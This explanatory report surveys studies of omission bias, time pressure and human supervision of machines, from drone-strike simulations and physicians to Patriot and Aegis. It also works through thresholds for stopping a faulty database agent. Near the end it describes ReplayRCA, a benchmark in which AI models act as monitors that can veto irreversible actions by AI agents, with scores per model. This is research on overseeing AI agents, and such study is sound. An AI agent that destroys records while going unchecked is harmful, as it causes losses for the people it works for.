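Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019) used time limits in *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*. Participants saw two pictures of a self-driving car that would kill either its passenger or a pedestrian. They had either five or thirty seconds to click on the outcome they thought the car's programming should produce. In the first study, the car was heading for the pedestrian and could swerve. In the second, it was heading for a barrier, which would kill the passenger. If people favour the default course, they should choose the pedestrian's death more often in the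 first study than in the second.

| Role the participant imagined | 5 seconds, heading for pedestrian | 5 seconds, heading for barrier | 30 seconds, heading for pedestrian | 30 seconds, heading for barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 17.5% | 17.0% | 28.7% | 24.2% |
| Passenger | 23.1% | 22.0% | 42.2% | 41.3% |
| Observer | 23.8% | 22.4% | 38.1% | 29.1% |

The figures show the percentage of participants who chose the pedestrian's death. Hurried participants spared the pedestrian more often, but the car's original course changed their choices by at most 1.4 percentage points. It made a little more difference to observers with thirty seconds, though its overall effect was not significant. In a laboratory study in Denmark, 128 people each made 84 decisions with a limit of five or sixty seconds. The time limit also affected whom they spared, and the default course again had no significant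 effect.

Either study alone would have been misleading. In the first, sparing the pedestrian meant changing the car's course, so time pressure seemed to make people more willing to act. In the second, it meant leaving the car on course, so the same preference would have looked like growing reluctance to act. In a student thesis at the University of Edinburgh, Miles found that people with seven seconds to decide were 1.32 times more likely to stay in their lane. This result has the same ambiguity, because staying in lane is the passive choice but is also what traffic rules favour.

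Participants in Frank and colleagues' studies had to click the outcome they wanted, so although the pictures showed a default, nobody could choose it by doing nothing. In the online studies, people could answer after the timer ended. The researchers therefore excluded slow answers from the five-second group and quick ones from the thirty-second group, which removed about a quarter of the first study's participants. The remaining groups may have differed in more than how long they had to answer. In the laboratory study, the researchers enforced the time limits and excluded nobody.

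Del Popolo Cristaldi, Palmiotti and Cellini (2024), in *Pulling the lever in a hurry*, found that time pressure alone did not change people's choices in moral dilemmas. Together, these experiments do not establish that time pressure weakens omission bias, and none gives clear evidence that pressure strengthens it.

### Cadets with four seconds to decide

There was also no sign that time pressure made people more reluctant to act in military decisions with an AI adviser. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025), 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy decided whether a simulated drone should attack. They had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide, depending on the block of trials, and an AI sometimes recommended a decision. In the morally difficult trials, an attack would kill enemies but might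 harm civilians or infrastructure, while holding fire could put allied troops at risk.

Participants attacked in 96% of the trials where an attack was clearly justified, 2% of those where it was clearly wrong and 60% of the difficult ones. The paper reports no other effect on attack rates. The study had only 36 participants, and the published statistics imply that the analysis of attack rates covered about 28 of them, so it could easily have missed a modest effect of the deadline. Participants had to press a button to hold fire as well as to attack, as in the academy's earlier battlefield task.

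The deadline did affect how responsible participants felt. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average rating fell from 73.3 with a 15-second deadline to 70.8 with a 4-second one, and from 75.2 without the AI to 69.1 with it. Salatino and colleagues connect the lower ratings with overreliance on the AI. However, they don't report how often participants followed its advice, and the 2.5-point drop under the shorter deadline, on a 200-point scale, would not necessarily change anyone's decision.

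### Drivers with two seconds to swerve

*Ethical Decision Making Behind the Wheel* (Samuel, Yahoodik and colleagues, 2020) seems at first to show that people freeze under time pressure. In the experiment, 32 people drove a simulated car at 45 miles an hour along a foggy road. Five pedestrians appeared in the car's path two seconds before it would reach a crossing. The lane to the left held one pedestrian for half of the drivers and was empty for the other half.

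Only 43% of the first group steered away from the five. The rest "chose inaction" (Wang, Miller and Zhang, 2025, *Decision Making in Driving Moral Dilemmas*). Samuel and colleagues conclude that two seconds is too short for drivers to make the choice they would make with more time.

But the experiment had no group with more time. Samuel and colleagues instead compared their result with a figure of 89% from an earlier virtual-reality study, in which people used a switch to divert a trolley. That task differs from steering a car out of fog in many ways besides the time limit. They also told their drivers to stay in the right-hand lane, and blacked out the screens five times in the final stretch to imitate glances away from the road.

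The group with an empty lane is more informative about omission bias. Ten of these 16 drivers (62.5%) swerved and avoided the pedestrians. The other six could have swerved without harming anyone, so slow reactions or the instruction to keep right are more likely explanations than reluctance to cause harm. When the other lane held a pedestrian, seven of 16 drivers swerved. A difference of three people could easily be chance, so the experiment provides little evidence that reluctance to harm the single pedestrian held anyone back.

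Wang and colleagues varied how long drivers could see a hazard before a possible collision. Their 31 students drove towards a bus and a truck in the oncoming lane, one of which suddenly pulled out in front of them. The students had 4, 5 or 7 seconds between first seeing the vehicles and reaching the point of collision. The researchers considered avoiding the bus the better choice because it could carry more people. Overall, students made the better choice 44% of the time at 4 seconds, 74% at 5 and 61% at 7.

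The averages combine two arrangements that produced very different results. When the truck pulled out, students could avoid the bus by driving straight on, and the share who avoided it rose from 65% to 84% to 90% as they had more time. When the bus pulled out, driving straight on meant hitting it, and the share who avoided it rose from 23% to 65%, then fell to 32%. More time therefore did not reliably help when the better choice required a swerve. Every student saw the scenarios in the same order, so practice may account for some of these changes. The students also tended to swerve right, whatever was in front of them.

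Unlike these drivers, the 61 participants in *Ethical Decision Making Under Time Pressure* (Yahoodik, Samuel and Yamani, 2021) were supervising a machine. They watched videos of an automated car and intervened if they thought it should change lanes. Five pedestrians appeared in one of the two lanes, either one, two or three seconds before impact. Participants tended to avoid the group of five. *Ethics or Self Preservation?* (Kaul, 2021), a small follow-up, reports that their responses became more random when they had only one second.

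Kaul replaced the pedestrians with bollards and analysed the answers of 19 people. Pressing the space bar moved the car into the other lane, and doing nothing left it where it was, as in veto mode. With five bollards ahead, participants pressed 96% of the time. With one bollard ahead and five in the other lane, they pressed 54% of the time, even though this made things worse. In that case, they pressed 89% of the time when they had one second and 36% when they had two or three.

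The effect of time was not statistically significant in this small sample. Still, the pattern is the opposite of what we would expect if a deadline made people passive or left them no time to press. Participants may have reacted to the obstacle in front of the car before they looked at the other lane. Similarly, a supervisor with one second to respond to a red warning might stop a run that was working properly before reading the warning. People who miss part of the evidence can therefore intervene needlessly as well as fail to intervene when they should.

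### When time runs out

A deadline can make an unbiased supervisor appear to have omission bias. Suppose she runs out of time in 30% of cases and, in the rest, decides to halt the agent 80% of the time in both veto and approval mode. In veto mode, the agent halts in 56% of cases (80% of 70%). In approval mode, it also stays idle when she doesn't answer, so it halts in 86%. The reversed-default test would show a gap of 30 percentage points in favour of inaction, caused entirely by unfinished decisions. To avoid this, an experimenter has to record whether a person chose to do nothing or was still deciding.

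Few of the experiments above can show how common such cases are. When a cadet ran out of time, the next trial began, with neither an attack nor a decision to hold fire. Frank and colleagues' laboratory study repeated each missed dilemma until the participant answered it. These designs help isolate people's judgement, but they leave out the feature that would matter most to a supervisor, that the machine acts when she does not answer.

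A shorter time limit leaves more decisions to the default, and how much that costs depends on which default the designer chose. With the costs from the worked example, halting is the cheaper default if 20% of unanswered alerts are real, and carrying on is cheaper if 5% are. A company that expects its supervisors to miss many deadlines should therefore set the default according to how often unanswered alerts turn out to be real.

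## Can training or explicit cost accounting change the decision?

Training can make people better at noticing a machine's errors, but there is little evidence that it makes them more willing to stop a machine they already distrust. Telling a supervisor what each mistake costs gives her a standard for deciding, though people often adjust to such figures less than they should. None of the experiments below tested either method on people with omission bias who were supervising a machine.

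### Does professional expertise remove the bias?

Doctors often decide whether to start a treatment, stop one or leave things alone, so they are a useful test of expertise. In *Omission bias and decision making in pulmonary and critical care medicine* (2005), Aberegg and colleagues sent written cases to 500 lung specialists, and 125 replied. Each doctor received one of two versions of three cases at random. *Omission Bias Influences the Medical Decisions of Pulmonary Specialists* (Aberegg and Terry, 2004) describes how the versions differed.

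The first case was a patient who probably did not have a blood clot in the lung. The doctor could discharge the patient or continue testing, which was the worse choice. When the tests had already been ordered, so that continuing required no action, 71% of doctors continued, compared with 53% when the tests had not been ordered. The second patient was in shock, and the doctor had to decide whether to insert a catheter into a large vein as well as giving drugs to raise blood pressure. 50% of doctors chose the worse option when it meant leaving things as they were, compared with 29% when it required a change.

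These differences of about 20 percentage points suggest that specialists also show omission bias. But the study had no comparison group of laypeople, so it cannot show whether expertise reduces the bias. Doctors might also have continued the tests because they assumed a colleague had ordered them for a reason.

The third case is the closest to a reversed-default test. The doctors read about an imaginary trial that found tube feeding, a routine but unproven treatment, to be harmful. In one version the feeding had already begun, and in the other it had not. Aberegg and Terry describe both versions as a choice between acting and doing nothing, with only the starting point changed. If the doctors had favoured inaction, more of them would have prescribed feeding in the first version than in the second. But the share who prescribed it hardly differed, at 54% and 50%.

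A later experiment found the opposite of omission bias. In *Impact of nonclinical factors on intensive care unit admission decisions* (2021), Ramos, Ranzani and colleagues asked 125 Brazilian intensive-care doctors who should get the last free bed. In one version, the doctors had to choose between an urgent patient and a patient without symptoms who was awaiting planned surgery. In the other, the bed was already reserved for the surgical patient, and the doctors could keep the reservation or cancel it and admit one of two urgent patients. The researchers considered an urgent patient the right choice in both versions.

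The odds of a mistake were about five times higher when the doctors had to assign the bed themselves than when the surgical patient already had the reservation, which is the opposite of what we would expect from omission bias. However, the 95% confidence interval was wide (1.4 to 19.6).

The second version also had an extra urgent patient, which may have made the doctors more willing to cancel the reservation. A trial by Altinger, Maher and colleagues, published in 2025 as *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, suggests that this is possible. In it, 402 American doctors decided whether to keep a patient's existing treatment plan. The doctors chose an alternative in 44% of decisions when they had one to consider and in 62% when they had two or more. Some of this increase could occur even if doctors chose at random, because a larger share of the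 options would be alternatives.

Other medical evidence is weaker. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care; a scoping review* found three articles that reported omission bias. One was a case report by doctors who thought they had worried too much about bleeding from an anticoagulant and too little about the spread of a blood clot when treating a 15-year-old boy. Their account illustrates the bias but does not show how common it is.

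Medical expertise also differs from training in how to compare the harms of acting and of not acting. *Intuitive weights of harm for therapeutic decision making in smear-negative pulmonary Tuberculosis*, an interview study of doctors in South Asia, suggests that awareness of omission and commission biases could improve decisions, but leaves testing the effect of training to future research.

### Practice with machine failures

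To deal with a machine's error, a person has to detect it, understand it and correct it. In *Understanding human management of automation errors*, McBride, Rogers and Fisk (2013) review earlier research under these three steps and conclude that design and training could help. Omission bias can prevent the correction even when the person has detected and understood the error.

Experiments on practice with failing machines have mostly measured detection. *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* is the main title of both Rieger and Manzey's study of luggage screening and an earlier paper by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012). In the earlier paper's first experiment, 56 engineering students supervised a space capsule's simulated life-support system. When a fault occurred, an automated aid gave most of them a diagnosis, which they could check by clicking on tank levels,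 flow meters and graphs.

After a series of correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one, and up to half of the participants who had the aid followed it. Of the 18 who followed it, seven had skipped some of the necessary checks. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed, and those readings plainly contradicted the aid. Participants who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had before, but those who missed it did not. Manzey and colleagues suggest that some people looked at the readings without taking them in.

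The second experiment tested how experience affects such errors. The aid gave the 88 participants either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before it made a critical mistake. Half of them had also seen it fail at the start. Manzey and colleagues report that failures had a stronger effect than good experience with the aid.

They had expected this because trust can reinforce itself. Each correct diagnosis makes checking seem less worthwhile, and people who skip a check usually suffer no harm, so they may skip more next time. A failure can interrupt this process. In earlier experiments on a similar task, between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and those who had never seen the aid fail were more likely to accept its diagnoses without proper checks.

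To find out why people followed the wrong diagnosis, the researchers stopped the second experiment immediately after each participant's decision and asked what the participant had checked and seen. Some had made too few checks, and others had opened the right readings but could not report them. A third group knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway. This group may have trusted the aid more than the readings. Their choice does not necessarily show omission bias, because participants had to order a repair whichever diagnosis they believed.

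People can also notice some of a machine's errors without special training. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, participants received advice on whether to manoeuvre left or right. They followed it 75% of the time when it was correct and 57% when it was wrong. A display intended to make the system more transparent did not significantly reduce how often they followed wrong advice.

Practice therefore appears to have helped in these experiments by improving how well people checked. A company could plant faults in the database supervisor's practice runs so that she learns not to rely on the status panel. This would help if she tends to miss delete commands, but it might not if she sees them and still waits.

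Training could make an operator better at noticing errors or more willing to act on them. To separate the two effects, a trainer could ask her to estimate the probability of an error before she decides whether to stop a run. Suppose that before training she lets a faulty run continue because she puts the probability at 5%, and after training she stops a similar run because she puts it at 20%. She has become better at noticing errors. If she said 20% both times but stopped only the second run, she has become more willing to act.

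### Patriot and Aegis

The United States Army and Navy have trained people to use similar air-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis, in very different ways. Both systems track incoming aircraft and missiles. In their most automatic settings, they fire at targets that meet certain criteria unless an operator stops them (veto mode). They can also identify a threat and leave the decision to fire to the operator, which is closer to approval mode.

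*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes how each service's training and doctrine (its official operating guidance) shaped its use of these systems. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default setting because operators would have very little time to respond to a ballistic missile. Critics said the training emphasised rote drills over judgement. Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War also encouraged crews to trust it.

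During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot air defense system was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them it misidentified coalition aircraft, and three people died. In some of the incidents, the system was not in automatic mode, and an operator confirmed the attack on a misidentified target. Kahn and colleagues attribute this to automation bias. Omission bias would instead have made the operator reluctant to confirm the attack.

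The Navy gave people a larger role. Several sailors help identify a target, even when Aegis could do so automatically, and a 1991 training manual warned that the equipment for telling friend from foe might malfunction. But this emphasis on human judgement did not prevent mistakes either. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military aircraft.

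These cases suggest that an organisation can influence how readily its staff trust a machine. They are not a controlled comparison, because the disasters occurred 15 years apart in different conflicts, and the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian ships at the time. A few well-known disasters cannot show how often each service's crews made the right decision. They also cannot show whether training overcomes a reluctance to act, because the operators fired when they should not have.

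### Showing people the costs

The students in Ritov and Baron's vaccination experiments saw the death rates and still rejected vaccines that would have saved lives, so showing people the figures does not by itself remove the bias. Changing the person's point of view, for example from patient to physician, also made no clear difference in the studies described earlier.

The way people compare options may matter more. Lemli and Landy (2025), in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, asked people about pairs of cancer treatment programmes in which one saved more patients and the other spared patients an unpleasant symptom. In one experiment, participants' answers favoured the programme that saved more lives 44% of the time when they chose between the programmes or rated them. The figure was 59% when the same participants stated how many patients one programme would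 have to save for the two to be equally ethical.

In a further experiment, participants who saw the programmes side by side rated the more effective one as more ethical, while those who saw them one at a time rated the two about equally. This suggests that people give numbers more weight when they compare them directly. A supervisor might therefore pay more attention to a $90,000 loss of records if her screen showed it next to the $10,000 cost of a needless outage.

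The further experiment also tested for omission bias. For some participants, the suffering was a symptom that the treatment left in place, and for others it was a side effect that the treatment caused. This made no significant difference to the ratings, whichever way participants saw the programmes. Since no omission bias appeared, the experiment cannot show whether a side-by-side comparison would reduce it. Each participant saw only one kind of harm, and Lemli and Landy point out that the bias may appear only when people compare the two. Lemli and Landy also excluded about half of the people they recruited for failing a comprehension check.

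Even with a clear display of costs, the supervisor must still judge how likely an error is. If she wants to avoid causing an outage, she may convince herself that the probability is 8% rather than 20%, which would make waiting appear justified. A company could guard against this by asking for her estimate before showing her the break-even probability.

### How far people move their threshold

Signal detection theory describes how people decide, from uncertain evidence, whether something is present. It distinguishes misses (here, failing to intervene when needed) from false alarms (intervening needlessly). It also provides a way to calculate how strong the evidence must be before a supervisor should act.

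The strength of a warning sign is its likelihood ratio, the share of faulty runs that show it divided by the share of sound runs that show it. In an earlier example, unexpected delete commands appeared in 60% of faulty runs and 5% of sound ones, a ratio of 12. If b is the share of all runs that are faulty, the odds of an error after she sees the sign are the likelihood ratio multiplied by b / (1 − b). She should stop the agent when these odds are greater than S/L, the cost of a needless stop divided by the cost of an unstopped error. This means she should stop it when

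likelihood ratio > (S / L) × (1 − b) / b.

With 2% of runs faulty, (1 − b) / b is 49. The table shows how the threshold changes with the cost of lost records, assuming a needless stop always costs $10,000. The weaker sign appears in 60% of faulty runs and 20% of sound ones.

| Cost of lost records | Likelihood ratio needed to stop | Stronger sign (ratio 12) | Weaker sign (ratio 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
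| $10,000 | 49 | Let it run | Let it run |
| $90,000 | 5.4 | Stop | Let it run |
| $180,000 | 2.7 | Stop | Stop |

In signal detection experiments, people usually move their threshold in the right direction when the payoffs change, but not far enough. Suppose the supervisor's threshold would be a ratio of 49 if both mistakes cost the same. When she learns that lost records cost nine times as much as an outage, she should lower it to 5.4. If she lowers it only to 15, she will let the agent run even when she sees the stronger sign.

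In this case, adjusting too little has the same result as omission bias, but the results would differ if the costs were reversed. If a needless stop cost nine times as much as lost records, the supervisor should raise her threshold from 49 to 441. If she raised it too little, she would stop the agent too often, whereas omission bias would still incline her to wait. An experimenter could therefore distinguish the two by changing which mistake costs more.

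Most signal detection experiments involve many quick decisions, such as whether a faint sound or image is present. A supervisor may see only a few real faults a year, so she has far fewer chances to learn where her threshold should be. A company could instead calculate the threshold and tell her which warning signs are strong enough to justify stopping the agent.

### What a record of interventions would need

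Supervisors could learn from their mistakes if they had a record of the losses from each decision, but records of ordinary work are incomplete. A supervisor usually finds out whether a run she allowed to continue destroyed anything, but she may never learn whether a run she stopped would have finished normally.

A simple count of mistakes can also mislead. Suppose she stops 100 runs that each have a 20% chance of being faulty. On average, 80 of the stops will be needless, so she will appear wrong four times out of five. The needless stops cost $800,000, but the other 20 prevent losses of $1.8 million. The company is $1 million better off, so training her to stop fewer of these runs would be a mistake.

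A usable record therefore needs the cost of every needless intervention and every missed one, and a way to find out what would have happened if the supervisor had decided differently. It should also include her estimate of the probability of error at the time, so that reviewers do not treat a reasonable decision as a mistake just because it turned out badly. How the company uses the record also matters because people who must justify their decisions can become more attached to the status quo when change would harm someone.

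When the machine is a software agent, a company can sometimes rerun the task to find out what would have happened otherwise. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) does this in a simulated online shop, where agents issue refunds, cancel orders, send emails and adjust stock. The supervisors are AI models rather than people. Before each irreversible action, a supervisor sees the run so far and either lets the action proceed or replaces it with another. It can intervene only once per run and does not know whether the run will fail.

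After an intervention, the researchers restore the shop to its exact state just before the supervisor stepped in. From that state, they have the same agent finish the task five times starting with the supervisor's replacement action and five times starting with its own original action. The difference between the two success rates is the effect of the intervention. They then deduct 5 percentage points per intervention as a penalty for interrupting.

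The second set of runs is necessary because an agent may recover without help. When Canale and Soulis restarted failed runs at a random step and repeated the agent's own action, the agent then succeeded 27.7% of the time. Without this comparison, a supervisor could get credit for successes it did not cause.

The supervisors watched 62 runs that were heading for failure and 25 that were heading for success.

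| Supervisor | Interventions in 62 failing runs | Improvement in success rate on failing runs (points) | Interventions in 25 sound runs | Average score after deductions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 | 45.5 | 2 | 29.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 | 43.5 | 3 | 27.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 | 35.5 | 1 | 21.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 | 32.9 | 8 | 19.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 | 30.6 | 3 | 18.1 |

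All five supervisors intervened in nearly every failing run, so a count of missed interventions would have made them look almost equally good. But their interventions differed in how much they helped. GPT-6.1 Sol tended to step in early and make the agent read a document or an order, which left the agent free to repeat its mistake later. It scored 45.2 points higher when it reviewed the same failed runs afterwards. The other three models that did both tasks showed no significant difference between the two tasks. This is a reason to test human supervisors' live decisions separately from their ability to explain an incident afterwards.

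The results do not show whether people would learn from such a record. The experiment also cannot detect omission bias, because a supervisor had to respond whether it was allowing the action or stopping it. The 5-point deduction is an assumption, since interrupting a sound run did almost no harm in the simulated shop. A company using this method would have to substitute its own estimate of what an interruption costs.

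Rerunning a task is also much harder outside a simulation. A company could copy its database and let a stopped agent finish the job on the copy, but it could not restore a customer's state of mind after an outage. The agent may also behave differently each time, so Canale and Soulis ran each continuation five times. Even so, rerunning a random sample of stopped tasks would give the supervisor some of the information she lacks.

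### Too many interventions

Measures that make people more willing to act can also lead them to act too often. In Ramos and colleagues' study, intensive-care doctors admitted nearly all the patients who clearly needed intensive care, but also made inappropriate admissions in 42% of one set of cases and 59% of another, where experts thought no patient should be admitted. A warning about the dangers of doing nothing would probably not have helped them.

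Suppose that, after losing a table, the database company trains its supervisors to stop the agent whenever they see unexpected delete commands. Of every 10,000 runs, 200 are faulty and 9,800 are sound. If the commands are the weaker sign, they will appear in 120 of the faulty runs and 1,960 of the sound ones. Stopping all of these runs prevents losses of $10.8 million but causes needless outages costing $19.6 million, so the rule would cost the company a net $8.8 million.

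If too many practice runs contain faults, they can also encourage supervisors to intervene too readily. In ReplayRCA, 71% of the runs were heading for failure, so a supervisor that intervened readily would often be right. GPT-6 Luna intervened in every failing run but also in 8 of the 25 sound ones, or 32%, though that rate is uncertain because the sample is so small. If a human supervisor interrupted sound runs at the same rate when only 2% of all runs were faulty, she would cause 3,136 needless outages in every 10,000 runs. Those outages would cost the company about $31 million, compared with $18 million if she never stopped the agent at all.
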